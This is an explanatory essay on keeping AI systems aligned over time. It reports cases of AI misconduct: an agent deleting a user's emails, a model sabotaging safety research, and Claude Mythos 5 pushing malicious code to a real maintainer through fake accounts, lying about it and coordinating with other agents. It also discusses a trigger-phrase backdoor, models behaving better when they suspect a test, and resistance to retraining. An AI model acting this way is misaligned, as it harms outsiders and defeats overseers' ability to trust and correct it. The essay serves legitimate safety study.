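Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job by training it further on a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that this can change behaviour unrelated to the job. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

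The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned by the standards of almost any developer or user. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

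In one variation of the experiment, the code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not show the broad misbehaviour. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the original examples most likely taught the model to act like someone who would secretly harm a user. In another variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

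Later researchers produced the effect more easily. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion weights. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed that the effect can also arise in more realistic training. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and when later given code from a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the project about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, much as the computer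 security class had.

Good behaviour also appears fairly easy to restore. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo most of the effect in a fine-tuned model.

GPT-4o's original weights still give the answers they gave before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is a different model that nobody had tested, so fine-tuning did not destroy a settled property of the original. Similarly, a kernel whose code has changed is no longer the kernel its developers verified. But seL4's developers can trace which of their proofs a change affects, whereas before 2025 few people would have thought to check a model's opinions of humanity after it was trained on 6,000 pieces of careless code.

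### The same weights in a longer conversation

A model's behaviour can also change without further training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied how three models with published weights stay in the character of a helpful assistant. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles. The roles differed most along one direction in this activity, with consultants and other helpful professionals at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. They could then measure how far a model had moved along this direction at each point in a conversation.

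In simulated conversations about programming, the models stayed close to the assistant's end. They drifted away from it when users talked about their emotional troubles, as they might to a therapist, or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful replies, and in one example a model encouraged a user's delusions. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range roughly halved harmful replies to prompts designed to exploit role-play, with little effect on the models' abilities.

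A new conversation restores the model's usual character, because the weights have not changed. A test made of short exchanges may be accurate about short exchanges, but it provides no evidence about the hundredth message from a distressed user. The models in this study were older and smaller than the best ones now in use, so the amount of drift may be different today. Developers would have to measure it in long conversations to find out.

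An agent that works for hours can also build up a record of its work that is too long for it to take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the record with a summary and continues from that. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. Compaction dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user tried to stop it from another device but couldn't. Before compaction, the same agent might have passed a test of whether it asked for confirmation.

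In another case they report, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed. Sheth and colleagues conclude that testers cannot verify the safety of agents like this just once, when people start using them, because an agent's later output may be riskier than anything it had produced by then. This fits the nightly-task case well, since the weights were fixed but the agent was rewriting a file that was part of the deployed system, so the system was no longer the one anybody had checked.

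### Well-behaved agents in a group

Großmann cites a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues (2026), in which organisations of models did better than single models on business goals but worse on ethical criteria. The study used twelve tasks in two settings, a consultancy advising on business problems and a software team, and the pattern appeared in both.

Dividing up the work may be part of the reason. An agent that writes only the pricing section of a plan may see nothing wrong with it, and an agent that would have objected to the whole plan may never read all of it. The experiment did not isolate this cause, and organising the agents differently might remove the effect. But it does show that testers who examine each agent alone can miss a difference that appears when the agents work together, even if no agent has changed for the worse.

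### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was using simulated computer networks to measure how well models could hack. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open so that the models could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to find out the most the models could do.

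In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model then concluded that the target network got its software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. It picked a project there without properly checking whether the project was connected to the exercise. The project was unrelated, and its maintainer was a real person who knew nothing about the test.

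Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Someone outside the institute examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model replied that there had been an honest mistake, made it look as though it had corrected the change, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted it, and the model continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

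The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. They eventually found 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. The institute found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases an alert person, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

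The runs were also less separate than the institute had intended. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

The exercise itself partly explains the behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions put the intended solution off limits, and in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, explaining that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

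Mythos 5 pursued the protected data, as its instructions literally asked, but this was not what the institute, its user, intended, and certainly not what the maintainer would have wanted. Nobody had shown that this model would leave strangers alone when it had a hard task, an open connection and no filters, so no established property failed. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

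### Did the model think it was all a simulation?

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it really believed this, it might have acted on a factual mistake rather than a willingness to harm people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for the institute by replaying the incident.

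The researchers started from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and they compacted its work into a summary, as the original exercise had done. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. In some replays, Mythos 5 continued the task while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. In others, the researchers instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

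With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The order worked far better than the evidence had, though with only 25 replays the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An order from the user might also carry more weight than a line in a summary.

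These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. Mythos 5 judged the action correctly when asked about it, but took the action anyway while working on the task. It would have scored well on a test made up of questions about right and wrong. Five of the other six models showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question, though, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

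Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. This one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it appears, because the maintainer was real and a bad argument for that true conclusion would have been easier to overlook. But Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

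Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents, in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. That statement at least gave the models a reason to think that nothing was real. In the replays, Mythos 5 had plenty of reasons to think that its situation was real.

### What newer models did

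The institute also built 100 varied, simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. In each, a model faces a hacking challenge, has already failed several times, and could attack an outsider to get further. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it stopped short.

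| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
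| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two models that never tried to deliver the code had different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to make an attack work. Opus 5.5 did not even develop an attack, and its reasoning mainly cited the limits of the task and the harm an attack would do. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone ahead, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that UK AISI found this in GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

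XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found that Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they disagreed about the reason. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute could not rule out that the newer models had detected that they were being tested.

### Noticing the test

Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Anthropic models did this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models which suspect such a test generally do not attack. Models can probably also work out more than they write down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 per cent of the time.

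A model that suspects it is being tested can look better behaved than it would be unobserved. If a model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in a fraction *b* of the other runs, a tester who does not separate the two kinds of run will measure an attack rate of (1 − *a*)*b*. With *a* at 90 per cent and *b* at 60 per cent, the measured rate would be only 6 per cent.

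The same formula gives the share of runs in which a model would have to suspect a test for suspicion to explain the whole improvement. For Opus 5's rate of 1 per cent to hide an unchanged rate of 60 per cent, that share would have to be more than 98 per cent. For Mythos 5.1, it would have to be 99.5 per cent. Either model would have to suspect a test in nearly every run, so some of the improvement is probably real. Suspicion could still explain all of it, because a model may notice a test and write nothing about it.

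Other measurements suggest that this happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29 per cent of transcripts another model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. Experiments also suggest that knowing about tests changes results. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that describe how evaluations are run. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, although nobody had trained them to be safer.

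The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the rest. The responses were fabricated, and a model that has detected this may attack more freely than it would attack a real target. Astra's 32 per cent may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, whereas the low rates of the newer Claude models may be too low.

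The institute nevertheless advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model thought the test was a simulation. Models sometimes mistake ordinary use for a simulation too, and Mythos 5 made that mistake about a real person. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it. Opus 5.5, which has the best record of the eight models, behaved well in the scenarios the institute built, but the experiments don't establish whether it would do the same in a situation it believed to be real.

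## Can upkeep work if one failure is fatal, or if AI does the upkeep?

When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, the maintainer refused the code, UK AISI's staff stopped the runs, and Anthropic's next models behaved better. Upkeep depends on people noticing a failure, surviving it, and having time to respond, as they did here. An AI system far more capable than people could remove these conditions by hiding what it was doing or stopping anyone from correcting it. Some researchers are more hopeful about growing capability because they expect AI systems to take over the upkeep and do it better than people can, so that people would have to get alignment right only once.

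### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to a review in Lawfare, they expect companies to build it because some executives already plan to, the profits would be large, AI could automate the research, and no law of physics prevents it.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument that researchers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. On this argument, a developer will at some point run AI that is strong enough, and the developer's alignment method will then have to work under conditions that no safe experiment could reproduce. If the method fails, nobody will be left to improve it. Running that system is a critical try, an attempt that may rule out any further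 attempt.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they can learn enough. A bank cannot tell whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because a thief would repay the ten dollars and wait for the larger sum. Similarly, an AI system may behave well while it is weak because it can work out that misbehaving would not yet benefit it.

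His best example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received a message again, so the engineers could not send another update to fix the mistake.

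A reader objected that this was an ordinary bug that more careful testing on Earth could have caught. That is probably true, but it doesn't help once the update has been sent. An organisation can repair most mistakes, but not one that disables its means of correction, so those means need much more care than the rest of the system.

In 1993 NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber but could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground, and no one knew about the leak in time to correct it.

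These cases show that problems allowing only one try are hard, but not that they are hopeless. Viking 1 landed and worked for six years. Another reader pointed out that both sides in a war have only one try, and one of them often wins. The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that aligning a superhuman system is difficult, and Yudkowsky has given such reasons elsewhere. It also depends on how alignment fails. A system that secretly seeks power might leave people no second chance, but they might survive any number of systems that cheat on programming tests.

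### Why some researchers expect many tries

Jan Leike argues that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models", as quoted in Transformer. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else, because new models need enormous amounts of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been very smooth.

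If they are right, dangerous tendencies should appear in models that are not yet good at acting on them. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, has argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. Mythos 5's lie to the maintainer fits this argument well, because it failed and researchers could then study the episode. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, also values "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test remedies on.

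Smooth progress helps only if people respond quickly enough. Yudkowsky's example is the French defence plan of 1940. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move their troops into place. The Germans advanced continuously, one unit after another, but faster than the French responded.

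Leike doesn't claim that iteration will always work. In another remark that Transformer quotes, he says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do far more, including hide their actions. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, since both think that people learn from weak models and they disagree about how much of that knowledge will hold for strong ones.

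It may also be possible to avoid some critical tries. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith recommends making sure that no single AI system can ever take over the world on its own. He thinks it would be harder to avoid every situation in which AI systems could take over together while still using superhuman agents throughout the economy. UK AISI's exercise, in which one agent's offer of cooperation helped later ones, is a small warning about such cooperation. A plan to have AI systems restrain one another must itself work the first time, as Yudkowsky would point out, but a plan that fails only if several independent systems fail at once may still be much safer than one that relies on a single system.

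### Organisations that could not afford the error

The Berkeley group first studied organisations that feared they would get no second chance after an error. Some of these organisations have good records, so upkeep can work without anyone making the fatal error and surviving it. Staff in these organisations correct small errors before they grow into a large one. According to a chapter that Roberts summarises, an organisation can learn from near misses, simulations and other organisations' accidents as well as from its own disasters.

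How far this helps with superhuman AI depends on why it worked. The staff of a nuclear plant may not know every route to an accident, but they know they are trying to prevent core damage and a release of radioactivity. They can rehearse in a simulated control room because the simulator follows the same physics as the plant. A reactor also behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. A faithful simulator of a superhuman AI system would need something much like the system itself, and the system might recognise the simulation.

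Even knowing about a hazard may not be enough if operators can't see it coming. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay writes that at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The operating manuals therefore prohibited those conditions. But the control system did not display the number operators needed to avoid them, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it.

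Roberts says that all three of the original organisations also took many years to become reliable. The United States began to regulate aviation in 1926, and in the 1930s controllers followed aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, without a direct radio link to the pilots. Aircraft crashed during those decades. A first error could be the last for a crew or an airline, but aviation continued, and the survivors improved the system. A fatal failure of superhuman AI would leave no survivors to learn from it, so the comparison is weakest against the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument. AI developers can still do as these organisations do and treat a small misbehaviour in a weak model as a near miss, and pay to investigate it even though nobody was hurt.

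### Surviving more than once

People who survive the first critical try may face another with the next generation of AI. If each try independently carries a 1 per cent chance of fatal failure, the chance of surviving 100 of them is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each try, the total chance of a fatal failure stays below 2 per cent however many tries there are.

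A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the dividing line between these cases is whether the risks of all the tries add up to a finite total. If they don't, people have no chance of surviving forever. For example, risks of 1 per cent on the first try, 1/2 per cent on the second, 1/3 per cent on the third and so on have no finite total. But the total grows so slowly that people would still have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million tries, so the exact dividing line matters little in practice.

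Weick's operators do well if they keep the risk of failure constant. But if one failure would be final and people keep building stronger systems, upkeep that only holds the risk constant will eventually fail, so each generation of systems has to be safer than the last.

### Handing over the upkeep

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to marriage and diplomacy. One reader asked whether an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be the solution. It would be a solution in an important sense, because the upkeep would continue without people having to do it.

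The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reason to hope for this. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time.

The argument is about what a system does when it helps to build its successor. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that its user loves long reports. If it wants its successor to share its own preferences, it will build one that also writes long reports, and the mistake will persist or get worse. If it is corrigible, it wants a successor that shares the user's preferences. It knows that it understands those preferences imperfectly and that the user would like it to understand them better, so it will build a successor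 that asks about them. Christiano describes corrigibility as "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". He compares development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small slip leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

He also thinks a system can be corrigible with only a rough idea of what people want. It takes little insight to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident support this claim but also show that predicting what people want is not enough, because the model could usually predict the objection to its attack but did not act on that prediction.

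Christiano himself acknowledges in his essay that a system that accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term goals may become an adversary as soon as those goals differ slightly from its overseer's. He adds that drift will correct itself only if it is small enough to leave corrigibility intact. Corrigibility learned in training can also fail in unfamiliar situations, as other learned behaviour can, so it doesn't protect against that kind of failure. He also reports Yudkowsky's worry that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than to be a rule that the system examines.

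An AI system that has only partly learned its goal often has a reason to resist further training, since that would change the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one that leads the system to accept updates, without making it worse at its task. The system predicts how much reward it would get if it could block updates without giving anything up, and the method uses that prediction to remove the advantage of actually blocking them. Developers would still have to get a trained model to adopt the new goal. They could not assume they would succeed, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code gave it attitudes that nobody had intended.

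### The error each generation passes on

Some simple arithmetic shows what Christiano's claim requires. Let *e* be the share of demanding tasks on which a system acts against its developers' intentions, and suppose that each generation of AI helps to train the next. The next generation's error is then

*e*<sub>next</sub> = *k* × *e* + *d*

*k* is how much of the existing error carries over after everyone's attempts to correct it, and *d* is the new error each generation adds, for example from new training methods or new abilities. Inherited error shrinks with each generation if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The table starts with an error of 0.10 and sets *d* to 0.05.

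| Generations later | Error if *k* = 0.8 | Error if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.23 | every task |

When *k* is 0.8, the error levels off at the value where the next generation's error equals the present one's. Solving *e* = 0.8*e* + 0.05 gives 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. When *k* is 1.1, the error keeps growing. By the tenth generation the formula gives more than 1, which means the system acts against its developers' intentions on every task.

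The error rises in both columns. A system with *k* at 0.8 is inside Christiano's basin, but its error still grows to two and a half times its starting value because it keeps acquiring new errors. Correction stops the error from growing without limit but doesn't make the error small. Even if *k* were zero, so that every inherited error disappeared, an error of 0.05 would remain. Developers who want an error of 0.01 with *k* at 0.8 have to reduce *d* to 0.002.

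The basin also has an edge. Suppose that *k* is 0.8 while the error is below 0.4, and 1.1 above that, because a badly misaligned system starts to resist correction. A system has settled at an error of 0.25, but in one bad generation *d* is 0.25 instead of 0.05, and the error rises to 0.45. Even if *d* then returns to normal, the next error is about 0.55, and it keeps growing. Years of stable results would have given no warning, and if the system is powerful enough, crossing the edge is the fatal failure that Yudkowsky describes.

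### How could anyone find out *k*?

In principle, three generations are enough to estimate *k*. If their errors are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.154, the error rises by 0.03 and then by 0.024, so *k* is 0.024/0.03, or 0.8. But this estimate is too sensitive to measurement error to be trusted. If testers measure the last error as 0.164, one percentage point too high, they will calculate a *k* of about 1.13 and mistake a safe value for a disastrous one.

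An experiment would give a better estimate of *k*. Researchers could take two versions of a model, one with an error of 0.1 and one deliberately made worse, with an error of 0.5, and have each help to train a successor in the same way. If the successors' errors were 0.13 and 0.45, the gap would have shrunk from 0.40 to 0.32, so *k* would be 0.8. The new error *d* cancels out, and a mistake of one percentage point in one successor's error would change *k* by only 0.025. Model organisms make such experiments possible. Researchers would have to run the experiment both with and without human help, because a *k* of 0.8 that depends on people checking everything does not show that people can stop checking.

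They would also need to detect errors equally well in every generation. Suppose the true error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.27, but testers catch three-quarters of the first model's errors and only half of the second's, because the second is better at recognizing tests. They will measure error rates of 0.15 and then 0.135 and report an improvement. A value of *k* measured on today's models also may not hold for superhuman ones, which is another form of the first-critical-try argument.

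Some early results suggest that AI can do useful alignment research. A newsletter post, *Anthropic's AI Learns to Align Itself*, reports that Anthropic had nine Claude models work on their own for five days on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one, which matters for overseeing superhuman AI. The models scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. They could try an idea, see its score and try again. Somebody still has to judge, without a score, whether a high result on this problem means that people can trust the stronger model.

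*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes small steps. AI systems about as capable as people could build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust, and the successor could do the same, so the first systems would not have to align a superintelligence directly. In the formula, small steps should reduce *d*. If each step brings half as much new error and *k* stays at 0.8, the error settles at 0.125 instead of 0.25. But if each step also gets half as much correction, *k* rises to about 0.89 and the error settles at about 0.24, so most of the benefit disappears. The plan therefore needs AI companies to do as much checking at each small step as they would at a large one, even though competition pushes them to do less.

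### Is correction keeping up?

Progress has recently sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the team's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

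The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica writes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, since progress depends on more than their labour. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

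Suppose that correction proceeds at a steady pace and removes a fifth of the inherited error in each generation. If new generations then arrive twice as often, each adding as much new error as before, correction has half the time and removes only about 11 per cent per generation. By the formula, this change alone raises the level at which the error settles from 0.25 to about 0.47.

If AI doubles the speed of correction as well, the error stays at 0.25. So the speed of AI research matters less than whether alignment work is speeding up equally. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and the Claude models' alignment experiment was also such a task, but finding out whether a model is hiding something is not. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their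 reasoning. This means that one of the main ways of noticing errors is getting weaker while new models arrive faster, though it doesn't prove that correction is falling behind overall.

Even the pace can be hard to judge in time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

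Amodei has come to think that AI companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for limiting how fast capabilities advance "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

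Critics think this is far too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because companies would carry on their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, and would probably require an agreement with China.

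Total delay is a good measure if the aim is to gain years for research. For upkeep, it matters more that the wait comes before a new model can pass its errors on to the next one. Even a short wait could lower *k* if people use it to find those errors and have the authority to extend it if they find any. But finding them takes time. UK AISI stopped the Mythos 5 runs on 28 July and published its replays of the incident in October, a gap about as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require and several times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

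## What happened when other fields declared something safe?

Health officials, aviation regulators, an air force and a space agency have each had to decide when they had checked enough to declare something safe. Investigators have recorded what each declared, what evidence they had, what work they continued afterwards and whether the declaration held. The health officials' declaration has held for more than 46 years. The others were followed by accidents that killed 346 people on two airliners, 14 British service personnel and seven astronauts.

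### A disease that people could finish

In May 1980 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that "the world and all its peoples have won freedom from smallpox", as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO commemorates the 40th anniversary of smallpox eradication* (2019). The last endemic case, meaning one caught through the ordinary spread of the disease, was in Somalia. A catalogue entry for WHO's *The global eradication of smallpox* (1980), the final report of the commission that checked the claim, dates the case to 26 October 1977.

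Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. The virus had no animal host, so it could not survive in nature once people stopped passing it to one another. Yellow fever also infects monkeys, so it would persist in forests even if every person were immune. Smallpox cases were also easy to spot, because patients developed a rash on the face and hands and were infectious mainly once they were visibly ill. Survivors did not go on carrying the virus. By contrast, most people infected with polio never know it. One dose of the smallpox vaccine protected a person for years, the freeze-dried form survived tropical heat, and vaccination often worked even a few days after exposure. A health team that found a patient could therefore vaccinate everyone nearby and stop the disease from spreading further.

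Once the last chain of infection ended, the disease was no longer a hazard in nature. As with the house that has no gas supply, nobody has to make daily adjustments to keep the hazard away.

Between 1973 and 1979, 77 experts from 49 countries served on 22 international commissions that checked for WHO whether smallpox was gone. The commissions read each country's records and then visited areas of their own choosing. They had to satisfy themselves that no case had occurred for two years and that the country's surveillance would have found one, since a lack of reports might have meant only that nobody was looking.

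Rough arithmetic shows why two years was long enough. Smallpox could not lie dormant in a population, so a chain of infection ended unless each patient infected another within about two to three weeks. A hidden chain lasting two years would have needed at least about 35 successive patients. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being noticed by a health worker, the chance of missing all 35 would be about 2.5 per cent.

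That calculation assumes that each patient has an independent chance of being noticed. In a district without surveillance, all 35 could go unnoticed, so the commissions focused on places where surveillance might have had gaps. Nomads and refugees moved between four countries in and around the Horn of Africa, so commissions had to visit all four at the same time. China had probably not had a case for many years, but WHO officials had no access to the country before 1972 and did not get a satisfactory account of how smallpox had ended there until a visit in July 1979.

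The standard was this strict in order to convince every government that it could stop vaccinating. Stopping freed money and staff for other diseases and prevented deaths from the vaccine, which killed about one in every million people who received it for the first time. It was a sensible trade, but most people born since then have no immunity, which makes any future release of the virus more dangerous.

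Smallpox could still be released because laboratories kept samples. In 1978, after the last endemic case, the virus infected a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and she died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the virus. WHO inspects them, and governments keep stocks of vaccine. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, so guarding the two laboratories may no longer be enough. The claim that smallpox no longer circulates has remained true since 1980 with very little upkeep, but a claim that it could never come back would have been false even then.

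### Approving a design and maintaining an aircraft

Aviation regulators never expected to finish dealing with the hazards of flight, so they divided safety work into two parts. A regulator grants a *type certificate* once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the safety rules. *Continuing airworthiness* is all the work that keeps aircraft built to that design fit to fly. Mechanics inspect the aircraft and replace worn parts, airlines report defects, and the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires a change across the whole fleet.

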